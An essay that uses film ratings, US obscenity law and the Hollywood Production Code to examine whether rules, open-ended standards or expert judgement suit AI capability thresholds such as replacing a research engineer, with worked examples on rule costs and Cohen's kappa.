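# Professional Norms and Formal Standards for Judging AI Capabilities: What Film Ratings Show

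## Rules, open-ended standards, norms and benchmarks

Many institutions have to sort cases into important categories that nobody has managed to define. Courts decide whether a book is obscene, and employers decide whether a junior colleague is ready for senior work. Institutions can write their criteria down in advance or trust people with the right experience to judge alike, and most do some of both. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same choice when they judge what their models can do.

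In the United States, a panel of parents decides whether a film suits a thirteen-year-old. The panel belongs to the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA), a division of the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade body of the large Hollywood studios. A PG-13 rating warns parents that some material may be inappropriate for children under 13. An R rating keeps out anyone under 17 who comes without a parent or adult guardian. Under the MPA's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), the panel picks the rating that it believes "would best reflect the opinion of most American parents". The document lists what raters should consider, including language, violence, nudity and drug use, but it does not weight these factors and mostly does not specify how much of each a rating allows.

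Deciding whether an AI model can replace a research engineer requires the same sort of judgement. Such a model might help build its own successors faster, so developers treat this ability as a capability threshold, a level at which they have said they will add safeguards or reassess risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists AI self-improvement as one of three areas that the company tracks. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the tests and risks of its three new models, OpenAI judged that none of them had reached the "High" threshold in that area.

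Its rival Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the jobs of entry-level researchers. It did so because its models had by then scored so high on most of its autonomy tests that the tests could no longer be used to distinguish between them, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic put a similar question to 18 people about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report, one of them thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it carry out tasks.

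### What the terms mean

A rule fixes the outcome in advance, so that applying it takes little judgement. Under the MPA's rule for swearing, a film that uses one of the "harsher sexually-derived words" more than once as an expletive gets an R. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Both rules allow exceptions. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, and CARA's raters may return a film to PG-13 by a two-thirds vote if they feel that most parents would accept the words in their context. Raters do seem to use this power. Under the MPA's updated guide for parents, *Common Descriptor Elements*, a PG-13 film may contain one such word "and, although not the norm, possibly one or two more" (Deseret News, 2025).

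An open-ended standard gets its content only when someone applies it to a case. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is an open-ended standard. "What most American parents would think suitable" and "able to replace an entry-level research engineer" are also open-ended standards.

A technical standard is a documented procedure or specification that experts have agreed on and a recognised body has published. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, take their definition, an "agreed-upon way to carry out a technical process", from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Society of Motion Picture and Television Engineers publishes such specifications for the digital files that cinemas project. As an AI example, Abdu and Jacobs cite IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems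 from the engineers' association IEEE.

A norm is a shared expectation about how to judge or act, sustained by the social or commercial consequences of ignoring it. Distributors that are not MPA members may release films without a rating, but those who want a wide release generally submit their films for one anyway, because many cinemas are reluctant to book unrated films. System cards began in much the same way. AI developers made a practice of publishing them before any law required it, and a company that released a major model without one could expect awkward questions.

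A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare AI models. *RSP Evaluations* reports that on a compiler-writing task in Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview had a pass rate of 77.2% and Opus 4.6 had one of 65.8%. Film rating has no exact equivalent, but a count of gunshots or expletives per hour, made the same way for every film, would come close. Such a count would rank films, but it would not by itself show where PG-13 ends. Similarly, a benchmark score does not determine any decision until someone specifies what happens at a given score.

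The word "standard" is confusing here because people use it in three ways. Lawyers mean an open-ended requirement that leaves much to later judgement. Engineers mean nearly the opposite, a specification that leaves as little to judgement as possible. In everyday speech, a standard is a level of quality, as when someone praises the standard of a school's teaching. A benchmark score is a standard only in this loose sense.

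Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI companies benefit when people confuse evaluations with standards. In other fields, engineers use evaluations to check a product against a standard that experts have already agreed on. In AI, the evaluation comes first and is treated as the standard, although new benchmarks appear constantly and there is little agreement about which of them suits which purpose. A developer can then choose the tests that flatter its model and still claim the authority of a standard-setting body. This argument concerns the authority of benchmarks more than their accuracy, since a benchmark that nobody agreed on might still measure its subject well. But it is a good reason to distinguish "benchmark" from "standard". "Formal standard" is a useful umbrella term for rules, technical standards and numerical thresholds, which are all written down before a case arises.

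### Why some categories resist definition

Defining an important category still leaves some cases in doubt. The best-known explanation comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who imagined a rule against vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly excludes cars, but it is much less clear whether it excludes bicycles or roller skates, which share some of a car's features and lack others. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this "open texture". A general word has familiar cases on which everyone agrees, and beyond them are cases in which there are reasons both for and against using it. Rules of interpretation can reduce this doubt but not remove it, because they too consist of general words that need interpreting.

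The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* gives the example of Lawrence Burr, who fitted iron wheels to his chicken coop and towed it down an English road behind a tractor. A statute made it an offence to use a vehicle on the road without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted Burr, apparently because they did not consider a chicken coop a vehicle. In 1951 an appeal court reversed the decision, reasoning that Parliament had wanted, among other things, to protect road surfaces. Both courts knew English well, but they seem to have disagreed about how far the law's purpose should determine the meaning of "vehicle".

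Hart thought better drafting would not have cured this, because the difficulty lies with the legislators as well as the language. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what to do about the ones they missed. Suppose a child brings an electric toy car to a park where vehicles are banned. The legislators had decided that quiet was worth excluding motorists, but they had not considered whether it was worth denying a child the pleasure of the toy. Whoever settles the case has to make that choice, and so makes the rule's original aim more definite. A rule detailed enough to leave no such choices would settle them all in advance, "but also in the dark".

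The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, thought that even this account gave too much weight to words. He imagined citizens wanting to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet few people would think the rule was meant to exclude a memorial. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) presents the example as Fuller's argument that a rule's language can never determine an outcome by itself. That claim seems too strong for most practical purposes, since raters can count expletives without a theory of what the count is for. Still, CARA's two-thirds vote deals with a similar problem, because a film can break the letter of the expletive rule and strike most parents as harmless.

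Hart also thought that rules work well where circumstances make little difference to how people judge an act. Legislators can forbid killing outright, with a short list of exceptions, because hardly any accompanying circumstance changes what people think of it. The precautions a person should take to avoid carelessness vary so much with the situation that the law asks for "reasonable care" and lets courts decide what that means in each case. Film rating deals with both kinds of subject. A particular expletive is easy to recognise, and many parents object to it in almost any setting. Violence has no single feature that dominates in this way, and the MPA expects only that violence in a PG-13 film will generally not be "both realistic and extreme or persistent". A research engineer's job, which mixes coding, planning and judgement, looks more like violence than like swearing in this respect.

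Open texture concerns the borderline cases of a category, but the philosopher W. B. Gallie described a kind of dispute that can extend to its central cases. His *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) compares two arguments about a picture. People who dispute whether it is painted in oils or in tempera agree on what those words mean and could settle the matter by inspecting the paint, but people who dispute whether it is a work of art may disagree about what would make it one.

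Gallie invented a championship in a game like skittles to show how such an argument can go on for ever without anyone being foolish. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction, others on height or spin. The title belongs to whichever team plays the game best, but there are no points or official judges, only supporters, and each group argues for its own team and its own idea of good play. Gallie doubted that a quantitative system could work here. A points table would have to favour some qualities over others, and so would adopt one side's answer to the question in dispute. A benchmark for a contested ability would have the same problem.

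Gallie first set five conditions for an essentially contested concept. People must use it to credit a valued achievement, the achievement must have several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently without absurdity, the concept must be open to unpredictable change, and its users must know that others contest their use. These conditions don't exclude cases where people use one word for two different things and only imagine that they disagree. Gallie therefore added that the rivals must all accept the authority of a shared exemplar, and that their competition must plausibly help to carry on what the exemplar achieved.

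Neither of the two judgements at the start of this section clearly meets all seven of Gallie's conditions. Parents weigh the parts of "suitable for a thirteen-year-old" differently, some minding sex more and others violence, but CARA does not have to decide which parents are right. By its own rules, its purpose is not "to prescribe socially-appropriate values" but to reflect those that a majority of American parents now hold, which turns a question of value into a question of fact, though a difficult one. The judgement about the research engineer has no revered exemplar, and some of the disagreement may be the kind of confusion that Gallie wanted to exclude. One employee may picture an engineer who completes the tasks on a list, and another an engineer who notices that the list is wrong. Asking a separate question about each would remove that confusion.

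A category can have a vague border, or people can disagree about what it is for, and the two problems need different remedies. Justice Potter Stewart's remark about obscenity, "I know it when I see it", could apply to either. Where only the border is vague, almost any sensible line will do as long as everybody keeps to it. Few people feel strongly about whether a half-audible expletive counts toward a film's rating. A dispute about purpose continues after a line is drawn, because the losing side thinks the line measures the wrong thing. Suppose two employees agree that a model can clear a task list but cannot tell a good list from a bad one, and still disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold. They need to decide what the threshold is meant to guard against, and a more exact score will not help them do that.

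### What it costs to write a rule

Even where a rule is possible, it may not be worth writing. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between rules and open-ended standards as an economic one. It distinguishes them by timing: lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a standard gets its content afterwards. A rule usually takes more work to write, because lawmakers must investigate the subject and decide what to require in advance. A standard usually takes more work to apply, because everyone who must follow it and every official who enforces it has to work out afresh what it requires.

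Kaplow stressed that how detailed a norm is and when its content is decided are separate matters. People often complain that rules catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones. Often the problem is that the rules are too simple, and a more complicated rule could fix it, though it would take more work.

In an invented example, a rule takes 100 units of effort to write and 1 to apply each time, while a standard takes 10 to write and 4 to apply. After *n* uses, the rule has taken 100 + *n* units and the standard 10 + 4*n*. The totals are equal at 30 uses, so the standard takes less effort if it is used fewer times than that, and the rule takes less if it is used more.

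| Number of uses | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 90 |
| 30 | 130 | 130 |
| 60 | 160 | 250 |

Someone who expects sixty uses should write the rule. But if the subject changes after twenty uses and the rule becomes worthless, the standard would have cost less, 90 rather than 120. If the subject changes every twenty uses and each change requires a new rule, sixty uses cost 360 under rules and 250 under the standard, provided that the standard's wording can stay the same.

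The expletive rule is worth having by this calculation, since CARA applies it to film after film and the words hardly change. The case for such rules is weaker for AI capabilities, which change quickly. Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026 and its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, a more capable model, twelve weeks later. A rule that closely fits one model's abilities may apply to only a few cases before later models make it outdated.

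Kaplow noted that people are more likely to conform to a rule when they can easily find out in advance what it requires. A producer who wants a PG-13, for example, can count the expletives in the script. The invented figures leave out this effect, and they also leave out the harm from wrong decisions. That harm could outweigh everything included in the figures when the decision is whether a dangerous model needs more safeguards.

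### Measuring agreement

An open-ended standard is of little use if each person who applies it reaches a different answer. Researchers therefore measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent judges give the same case the same label. The raw percentage overstates how well the judges agree, since two people who labelled films at random would agree on some of them. In 1960 the American psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic, kappa, that corrects for chance agreement.

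Suppose two raters each sort the same 100 films into PG-13 or R. They agree on PG-13 for 50 films and on R for 30. They disagree about the other 20, and each rater chooses R for 10 of those.

| | Rater B: PG-13 | Rater B: R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: PG-13** | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| **Rater A: R** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The raters agree on 80 films, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each of them chooses PG-13 for 60% of films and R for 40%. If they did so without regard to the films, they would both say PG-13 in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of cases and both say R in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which makes a chance agreement of 0.52. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that the raters could have achieved beyond chance:

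κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48 ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as the raters. If both raters had chosen PG-13 for 75 films and R for only 5, with the same 20 disagreements, observed agreement would still be 0.80, but chance agreement would rise to 0.745 and kappa would fall to about 0.22.

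The calculation needs independent judgements of many cases, which are not always available. CARA's raters fill in ballots before they confer, but CARA keeps the ballots confidential. Anthropic's 18 employees seemed to agree strongly, since 17 of them did not say that the model could already replace an entry-level colleague. But they judged only that model, so their answers cannot show whether they would have judged a better or worse one differently.

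Kappa also cannot show whether the raters are right. Two raters who both overlooked drug use could agree on every film, score a perfect 1, and still misjudge what parents think. To catch the mistake, somebody would have to compare their ratings with evidence from outside the panel, such as a poll of parents. For the research engineer, that evidence would be a trial in which the model took over an engineer's work for some months and the employer looked at what got done.

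## Obscenity law and "I know it when I see it"

American courts began applying the word "obscene" to films when cinemas charged five cents. An exhibitor who misjudged the word's meaning could face a fine or jail. In 1907 Chicago gave its chief of police the power to inspect every moving picture before it was shown to the public. He had to refuse a permit if the picture was immoral or obscene, and grant one otherwise. Jake Block and other owners of cheap theatres sued the city after the chief turned down 200 or 300 films. One of their complaints was that the ordinance gave him no standard to judge by.

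The Illinois Supreme Court rejected this complaint in *Block v. City of Chicago* (1909). The court thought that no definition could improve on the words themselves, because "the average person of healthy and wholesome mind" knew what they meant and could apply them to any picture. It admitted that the "shameless and unclean" would find nothing obscene and that some people of good morals would excuse anything with artistic merit, but it set both groups aside as exceptional.

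That makes the claim of agreement almost impossible to test. If people who disagree are automatically not average, average people will always agree. The judges' own use of the words was not very reassuring either. They declared two of the films, *The James Boys* and *Night Riders*, immoral, reasoning that films about outlaws must show crime. They had apparently watched neither film, since the appeal rested on the theatre owners' written complaint.

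Other governments soon copied Chicago's ordinance. According to Piepenburg (2018), in *Not Yet Rated*, Pennsylvania set up statewide censorship in 1911, and Ohio and Kansas followed in 1913. In the 1920s, Chicago's censors would license the film *Chickie* only for people over 21. The producer wanted an unrestricted permit and argued that a jury must represent the average person. A jury sided with the producer, but the appeal judges rejected this argument. They watched the film themselves, found it immoral for adolescents, and reversed the verdict.

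By 1954 the Illinois Supreme Court had defined "immoral" and "obscene", words it once considered beyond definition. Both now applied to a film if its main purpose or effect was to arouse sexual desire in a normal person, and if this outweighed its artistic or other merits. An outlaw film like *The James Boys* would probably have been allowed under this definition. The average person of 1909 had supposedly known what the words meant, but the courts had since changed what they covered. Even so, Justice Michael Musmanno of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court told a congressional subcommittee in 1959 that "obscene" was no more indefinite than "cat".

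### The test in Roth

By then the U.S. Supreme Court had attempted a national definition. In *Roth v. United States* (1957), it held that the First Amendment, which guarantees freedom of speech, does not protect obscenity, so the justices had to explain how to recognise it. They rejected an 1868 English test under which a book could be obscene because of the effect of a few isolated passages on the most susceptible readers.

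Under *Roth*, a judge or jury had to ask whether the dominant theme of the work, taken as a whole, would appeal to the average person's "prurient interest", applying "contemporary community standards". A California statute of the period defined prurient interest as a shameful or morbid interest in nudity, sex or excretion. The reference to community standards came from Judge Learned Hand's 1913 suggestion that "obscene" should mark "the present critical point in the compromise between candor and shame". The standard was open-ended by design, since the compromise would shift as people's notions of decency changed.

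Five justices supported the test. But Justice William Brennan, who wrote it, later pointed out that they had agreed on it without reference to the particular material in the case. They found it much harder to agree about actual books and films.

### What Stewart wrote

Nico Jacobellis managed a cinema in Cleveland Heights, Ohio, where he showed *The Lovers*, a French film about a bored wife who leaves her family for a young archaeologist. The film has one explicit love scene, in the last reel. An Ohio court convicted him of possessing and exhibiting an obscene film, fined him $2,500, and ordered that he be sent to the workhouse if he did not pay.

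In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three, but no opinion had the support of more than two justices. Brennan applied *Roth* and treated the whole nation as the relevant community. He noted that the film had played in about 100 of the larger American cities, including two others in Ohio, and that at least two leading critics had rated it among the best films of its year. Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas thought the Constitution forbade such prosecutions altogether. Chief Justice Earl Warren, who would have upheld the conviction, thought community standards were local and that nobody could prove a national one existed.

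Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a one-paragraph opinion that the Court in *Roth* had been "trying to define what may be indefinable". He concluded, partly from the Court's decisions since *Roth*, that the Constitution let governments punish only "hard-core pornography". He declined to define this further and wrote that "perhaps I could never succeed in intelligibly doing so ..."

Stewart had a criterion, narrower than the one in *Roth*, and gave some legal grounds for it, but he could not define it. He therefore conceded less than people often suppose. He also had the easier task of recognizing what *The Lovers* was not. Justice Arthur Goldberg, who had also watched the film, called its love scene "fragmentary and fleeting". A person can be sure that such a film is far from hard-core pornography without knowing where hard-core pornography begins, so Stewart's success with *The Lovers* is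 poor evidence that he could have sorted the difficult cases.

He also did not describe the film or compare it with something he would have called hard-core, so a reader cannot tell whether the brevity of the scene, the camera angles or the seriousness of the story mattered to him. Warren asked who could define "hard core pornography" any more clearly than "obscenity". The question was fair, though a narrower category may still leave fewer doubtful cases.

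The law professor Paul Gewirtz defended Stewart in a 1996 essay, *On "I Know It When I See It"*. He thought the phrase was shocking only because it appeared in a Supreme Court opinion, where readers expect deductions from legal principles. He believed that emotion and intuition have a proper place in judging, and that Stewart was candid about a nonrational element that other judges tend to hide.

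Wright (2006), in an article on judicial intuition, objected that intuitions need not be nonrational. This may be a better defence of Stewart than Gewirtz's own. A judge who has seen many sexually explicit films may notice real differences between them without being able to list them. If so, the judge should give similar films the same answer, and other judges with similar experience should mostly agree.

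Stewart's candour doesn't help a cinema manager who needs to know before showing a film whether doing so would be a crime. It also doesn't help an appeal court check the judgement, because without reasons it is hard to say whether a later decision is consistent with an earlier one. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *Jacobellis v. Ohio*, Stewart came to regret the phrase and lamented that it might become his epitaph.

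### Reversal without reasons

The next attempt at a definition came in *Memoirs v. Massachusetts* (1966), a case about John Cleland's eighteenth-century erotic novel, *Memoirs of a Woman of Pleasure*. Three U.S. Supreme Court justices wanted judges to make three separate findings before calling a work obscene: that its dominant theme appealed to a prurient interest in sex, that it was "patently offensive" by contemporary community standards, and that it was "utterly without redeeming social value". Even a little value would save it. The three justices rejected the view of Massachusetts's highest court that a book could be obscene without being completely worthless. Prosecutors now had to prove that a work had no social value, which is difficult to do beyond reasonable doubt.

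No other justice adopted the test. Brennan set out the rival positions in a long dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* (1973). By 1967 the nine justices held six views of what a government could ban:

| Justices | What a government could ban as obscene |
|---|---|
| Black, Douglas | Nothing |
| Stewart | Hard-core pornography |
| Harlan | Hard-core pornography for the federal government; for the states, anything that their courts reasonably found to treat sex in a fundamentally offensive way |
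| Warren, Brennan, Fortas | Material that met all three parts of the *Memoirs* test |
| Clark | Prurient and patently offensive material, with social importance considered as part of the same judgement |
| White | Material whose main theme was prurient and went beyond customary limits of candour |

That year the justices found a way to decide cases without choosing between these views. A clerk at a New York newsstand had sold a plainclothes policeman two paperbacks, *Lust Pool* and *Shame Agent*. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Redrup v. New York* (1967) dealt with his conviction and two similar cases, from Kentucky and Arkansas, involving magazines. An unsigned opinion listed several of the justices' tests and concluded that the judgments could not stand under any of them. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. He wrote that the Court had agreed to hear the cases to settle other questions, and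 had now avoided those questions by ruling on the one it had deliberately left out.

For the next six years the Court reversed a conviction whenever at least five justices, each applying a separate test, thought the material was not obscene, usually without giving an explanation. In *Friedman v. New York* (1967), five weeks after *Redrup*, the justices agreed to take the case, reversed the judgment and cited *Redrup*, all in two sentences. They disposed of 31 cases this way.

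The method had the advantage of clearing people whom most of the justices thought innocent, without making them wait for a theory of obscenity. It also shows that judges can agree on a verdict without agreeing on the reasons. A statistic such as kappa would count this as full agreement, because it compares only the labels judges choose. But lower courts needed the reasons, since they had to decide about books and films the Supreme Court had never seen.

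The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hoyt v. Minnesota* (1970) shows how little the bare results of earlier cases helped lower courts. Six of the seven justices on Minnesota's highest court had studied *Redrup* and other decisions and found the material before them obscene. The Supreme Court reversed them without a full opinion. Three justices dissented, unable to believe that the Minnesota judges were "so obviously misguided". Since six experienced judges could not predict the outcome from the precedents, a newsstand clerk was unlikely to do so.

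Sixteen years after writing the *Roth* opinion, Brennan dissented in *Paris Adult Theatre*, and Stewart joined him. Brennan wrote that the justices had assumed they knew obscenity when they saw it but were "manifestly unable to describe it in advance" except in terms too elusive to be useful.

Brennan thought that vague obscenity laws did harm even when courts eventually reached the right result. People could not tell what was criminal, so some sellers were afraid to sell lawful books, and the police were more likely to enforce the law erratically. Three cases in 1966 had produced fourteen separate opinions, after which Black remarked that not even "the most learned judge" could know in advance what the Court would call obscene. The vagueness also burdened the Court. In *Roth*, Brennan had expected a few marginal cases, but he now reported that nearly every case was marginal and therefore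 raised a difficult constitutional question.

Brennan also concluded that the justices could not have avoided these problems by settling on one test, because phrases such as "patent offensiveness" and "serious literary value" would still mean different things to people with different experience and outlooks. *Roth* supports his view, since five justices accepted the same sentence in that case but soon disagreed about how to use it. He proposed that the government stop banning sexual material for consenting adults, but he left open its power to protect children and unwilling viewers.

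### Community standards after Miller

On the same day, in *Miller v. California* (1973), five other justices agreed on a new definition of obscenity, the first to win a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court since *Roth*. The case began when a restaurant manager in Newport Beach and his mother opened an envelope containing five unsolicited brochures for illustrated sex books. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the practice begun in *Redrup* had made the Court "an unreviewable board of censorship for the 50 States".

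Under *Miller*, a work is obscene only if it meets three conditions:

- the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to the prurient interest;
- the work shows or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines;
- the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

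The second condition is partly a rule, because legislators have to list the kinds of conduct in advance. Burger offered examples such as "ultimate sexual acts". A seller can check a film against the list and is safe if nothing in the film is on it. The rest remains open-ended. Jurors decide what is patently offensive and what appeals to the prurient interest, and Burger regarded both as essentially questions of fact that they could answer by local standards. The third condition made prosecution easier than it had been under the *Memoirs* test, because a trace of social value no longer saved a work.

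The Court soon had to limit what local juries could do. A jury in Albany, Georgia, had convicted a cinema manager, Billy Jenkins, for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a 1971 film about two men's sexual lives from college to middle age. Georgia's highest court upheld the conviction. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), all nine justices voted to reverse it. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that juries did not have unlimited discretion over what was patently offensive. Viewers could understand that sex was taking place in some scenes, but the camera did not focus on the actors' bodies at those moments, and nudity alone was not enough to make the film obscene.

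Rehnquist reached this conclusion after the justices had watched the film themselves, a practice *Miller* was supposed to make less necessary. Brennan noted that the Court was still deciding case by case. *Jenkins* improved on *Redrup* in one respect, because Rehnquist named the features of the film that mattered. His opinion gave exhibitors some guidance that the order in *Friedman* had not.

The *Miller* test also assumes that a community has standards and that twelve of its members can report them. The psychologist Daniel Linz and colleagues tested this in *Estimating Community Standards* (1991), using sexually explicit material from an obscenity prosecution in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. They recruited adults from the county, randomly assigned some to view the material, and asked them questions based on the legal test. Most viewers did not find that it appealed to a prurient interest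 or was patently offensive. In a 1995 study in western Tennessee, Linz and colleagues showed residents sexual films and violent "slasher" films. The residents tended to object more to the slasher films, although obscenity law covers only sex.

People who agree to watch explicit films for a study may be more tolerant than neighbours who refuse, so the results probably overstate what these communities would accept. But the studies show that a prosecutor's sense of local opinion can be very different from what a sample of residents report.

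Even a jury without such bias would be a small sample. Suppose 60% of a county's adults would tolerate a certain film, and a court picks twelve of the county's adults at random, each of whom votes on personal opinion. About 16% of such juries would start with a majority against the film, and another 18% would be evenly split. Discussion might move some of these juries toward the county's view, but it might also move other juries away from it. Jurors are supposed to speak for the average person rather than for themselves, but that would help only if they knew what the average person thought. A survey of several hundred residents would measure the county's view much better.

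But it would not settle whether the state should ban the film. Two presidential commissions gave opposite answers, according to the UMKC School of Law's *Regulation of Obscenity*. In 1970, the Lockhart Commission recommended that governments drop criminal penalties for pornography, except when it depicted minors or was sold to them. Under President Reagan, the Meese Commission recommended that governments keep enforcing the law against hard-core material even when only adults were involved. Both commissions could have agreed on which films were hard-core and still disagreed about what to do with them.

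Obscenity prosecutions later fell drastically. *Roth v. US*, Sikkenga's introduction to the 1957 case, attributes this to changing social mores and to the difficulty of applying the *Miller* test, especially to the internet. Prosecutors may have brought fewer cases because they could not tell which ones they would win, so the fall is not good evidence that *Miller* made obscenity easier to recognise.

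Recognizing obscenity without defining it worked best when a film was far from the border. All nine justices voted to clear *Carnal Knowledge*, though four of them had rejected the *Miller* test a year earlier and still disagreed with the others about the law. But the jurors in Albany and the judges of Georgia's highest court had considered the same film and decided the other way. Such disagreement could have serious consequences for a cinema manager. Jacobellis had to take his case to the Supreme Court to escape a fine and the threat of the workhouse, whereas a studio that misjudges a film's rating can cut a scene and submit the film again.

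## From a written production code to voluntary film ratings

Before Hollywood had ratings, the studios tried to regulate films with a written list of what they could not show, because they were afraid of censors. In 1915 the U.S. Supreme Court had ruled that films were purely a business with no claim to free speech, so states and cities could censor them. By 1926, seven states and more than 100 cities had set up censorship boards, according to *G Is for Golden* (2018), a history by the MPAA, the trade body now called the MPA. The boards objected to different things. Pennsylvania's board disliked any reference to pregnancy because it might disillusion children who believed in the stork, while New York's cut a scene of a chimpanzee having its diaper changed. Studios had to prepare several versions of the same film to satisfy all the boards.

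The studios had founded the trade body in 1922 and hired Will Hays, a former postmaster general, to run it. In 1927 Hays and six other men agreed over lunch on a list of "Don'ts and Be Carefuls", as Piepenburg recounts. The "Don'ts" included profanity, drug trafficking and ridicule of the clergy. The "Be Carefuls", which producers could show if they handled them tastefully, included surgical operations, safe-cracking and lustful kissing, "particularly when one character is a 'heavy'".

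The list mostly summarized what censors already cut. A producer who followed it could avoid paying for scenes that much of the audience would never see. Producers had a strong reason to do so, since more than 60% of domestic sales came from places with censors, according to Maltby in *The Production Code and the Hays Office*. But they faced no penalty for ignoring the list, and some scrawled "Return to sender" on the envelope it came in. In 1929 producers submitted only 21% of their scripts for review. By the end of that year, state and city censors were ordering more cuts than ever and Congress was considering a censorship bill.

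Sound gave producers a reason of their own to want clearer rules. A local censor could easily cut a scene from a silent film, but cutting an early sound film put the voices out of sync with the picture. Producers therefore wanted to know before filming what they could keep.

### The Production Code

The studios adopted the Production Code in March 1930. Its main author was Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest who believed that films should teach sound morals. Irving Thalberg, the head of production at MGM, had argued in a rival draft that films were entertainment and had little moral influence either way. The published Code was a compromise. It began with three general principles, the first being that no picture should "lower the moral standards of those who see it". A longer list of "particular applications" followed, covering subjects such as crime, sex, profanity and costume.

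The Code therefore combined an open-ended standard with a set of rules, and did not explain how the two were related. This caused trouble almost at once, because a studio could obey the rules and still violate the standard. In the 1931 film *Safe in Hell*, the heroine sacrifices her life rather than her virtue, an ending that kept a sordid story just within the rules. A Jesuit magazine admitted that *Possessed* and *Back Street* did not contain a single objectionable line, but still called them among the most vicious films of the season because they invited audiences to approve of the heroines' love affairs.

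Banning one subject also tended to push studios toward another. In September 1931, the producers agreed to stop making gangster films. Three months later Jason Joy, who ran the office that reviewed scripts, wrote that it was "almost inevitable" that studios would turn to sex, because crime was practically denied to them and box-office takings were down. By the following autumn, he counted 24 films about illicit sex among the 111 in production.

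Historians disagree about how far the studios complied in these years. The film historian Thomas Doherty, in his introduction to Primary Source Media's *Hollywood and the Production Code* (2006), writes that the studios mostly ignored the Code until 1934. Maltby thinks this is an exaggeration that the industry encouraged because it wanted to appear repentant in 1934. By his account, censors were already ordering 30 to 50% fewer cuts because of the Code, and studios had been required to submit scripts since 1931. Both historians agree that Joy's office had little power. If it objected to a film, the studio could appeal to a jury of production heads from the member companies, who might soon want a favourable ruling themselves.

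### How Joseph Breen's office enforced it

The pressure for stricter enforcement came mostly from outside the film industry, but Joseph Breen, a Catholic journalist who worked for Hays, helped from inside. He wrote regularly to clergy and Catholic editors about how to force the studios to obey. In April 1934 the Catholic bishops announced the Legion of Decency, whose members pledged to stay away from indecent films. The Legion's only large boycott was in Philadelphia, where Warner Bros., the studio that had resisted the Code most, owned many cinemas. Newspapers reported a 40% fall in takings.

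In June the studios gave way. They abolished the jury, renamed Joy's old office the Production Code Administration, and put Breen in charge. Member companies agreed not to release any film without a certificate from him. A studio that disagreed with Breen could appeal only to the trade body's board in New York.

The formal penalty for breaking this agreement was a $25,000 fine. Piepenburg writes that the fine applied to member companies, but Doherty writes that it applied to studio-affiliated cinemas that showed a film without Breen's seal. Maltby calls the fine "window dressing" and reports that the association never tried to collect it. Doing so would probably have broken antitrust law.

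The main penalty for releasing a film without a seal was losing access to cinemas. Five companies owned 70% of the first-run cinemas in the major cities, and these cinemas agreed to show only films that Breen's office had approved. Other cinemas chose films by their first-run earnings, so a film without a seal had little chance of making money anywhere. By the trade body's own estimate, 98% of the films playing in American cinemas had the seal by 1938.

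Between 1935 and 1945, Breen's office rejected only 40 of nearly 6,000 submissions outright, or about 0.7%, and it later approved 13 of the 40. The rate was low more because his office became involved early than because Breen was lenient. His staff read scripts before filming began and sent the studio a list of objections. Writers often put in lines they expected to lose so they could trade them for others they wanted to keep. By the time a film was finished, both sides had usually settled their differences.

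The negotiations relied heavily on Breen's judgement. His staff looked for "compensating moral values", so a film could show a sin if the story made clear it was wrong, usually by punishing the sinner. Maltby retells an exchange in which the director Josef von Sternberg described a scene as a "brief romantic interlude". Breen told him to stop being evasive and said, "We can help you make a story about adultery, if you want". Breen cared less about whether adultery appeared than about what the audience would conclude from it, which could not be decided from a list of forbidden subjects.

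Over time, writers and directors learned what Breen would accept. When his office read the script of *His Girl Friday* in 1939, its objections included the word "lousy", which British censors always deleted, and a hint that one character was a prostitute. The director and producer settled everything with Breen amicably in one meeting. The studios had at first treated the Code as an imposition, but by then it was an ordinary part of making films.

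### Why the Code collapsed

The Code's enforcers first lost control of the cinemas. In *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948), the Supreme Court found that the major studios had conspired to restrain trade in distributing and showing films. The studios then had to separate from their cinemas. Independent cinema owners could book unapproved films and keep the profits, without worrying about the effect on the Code.

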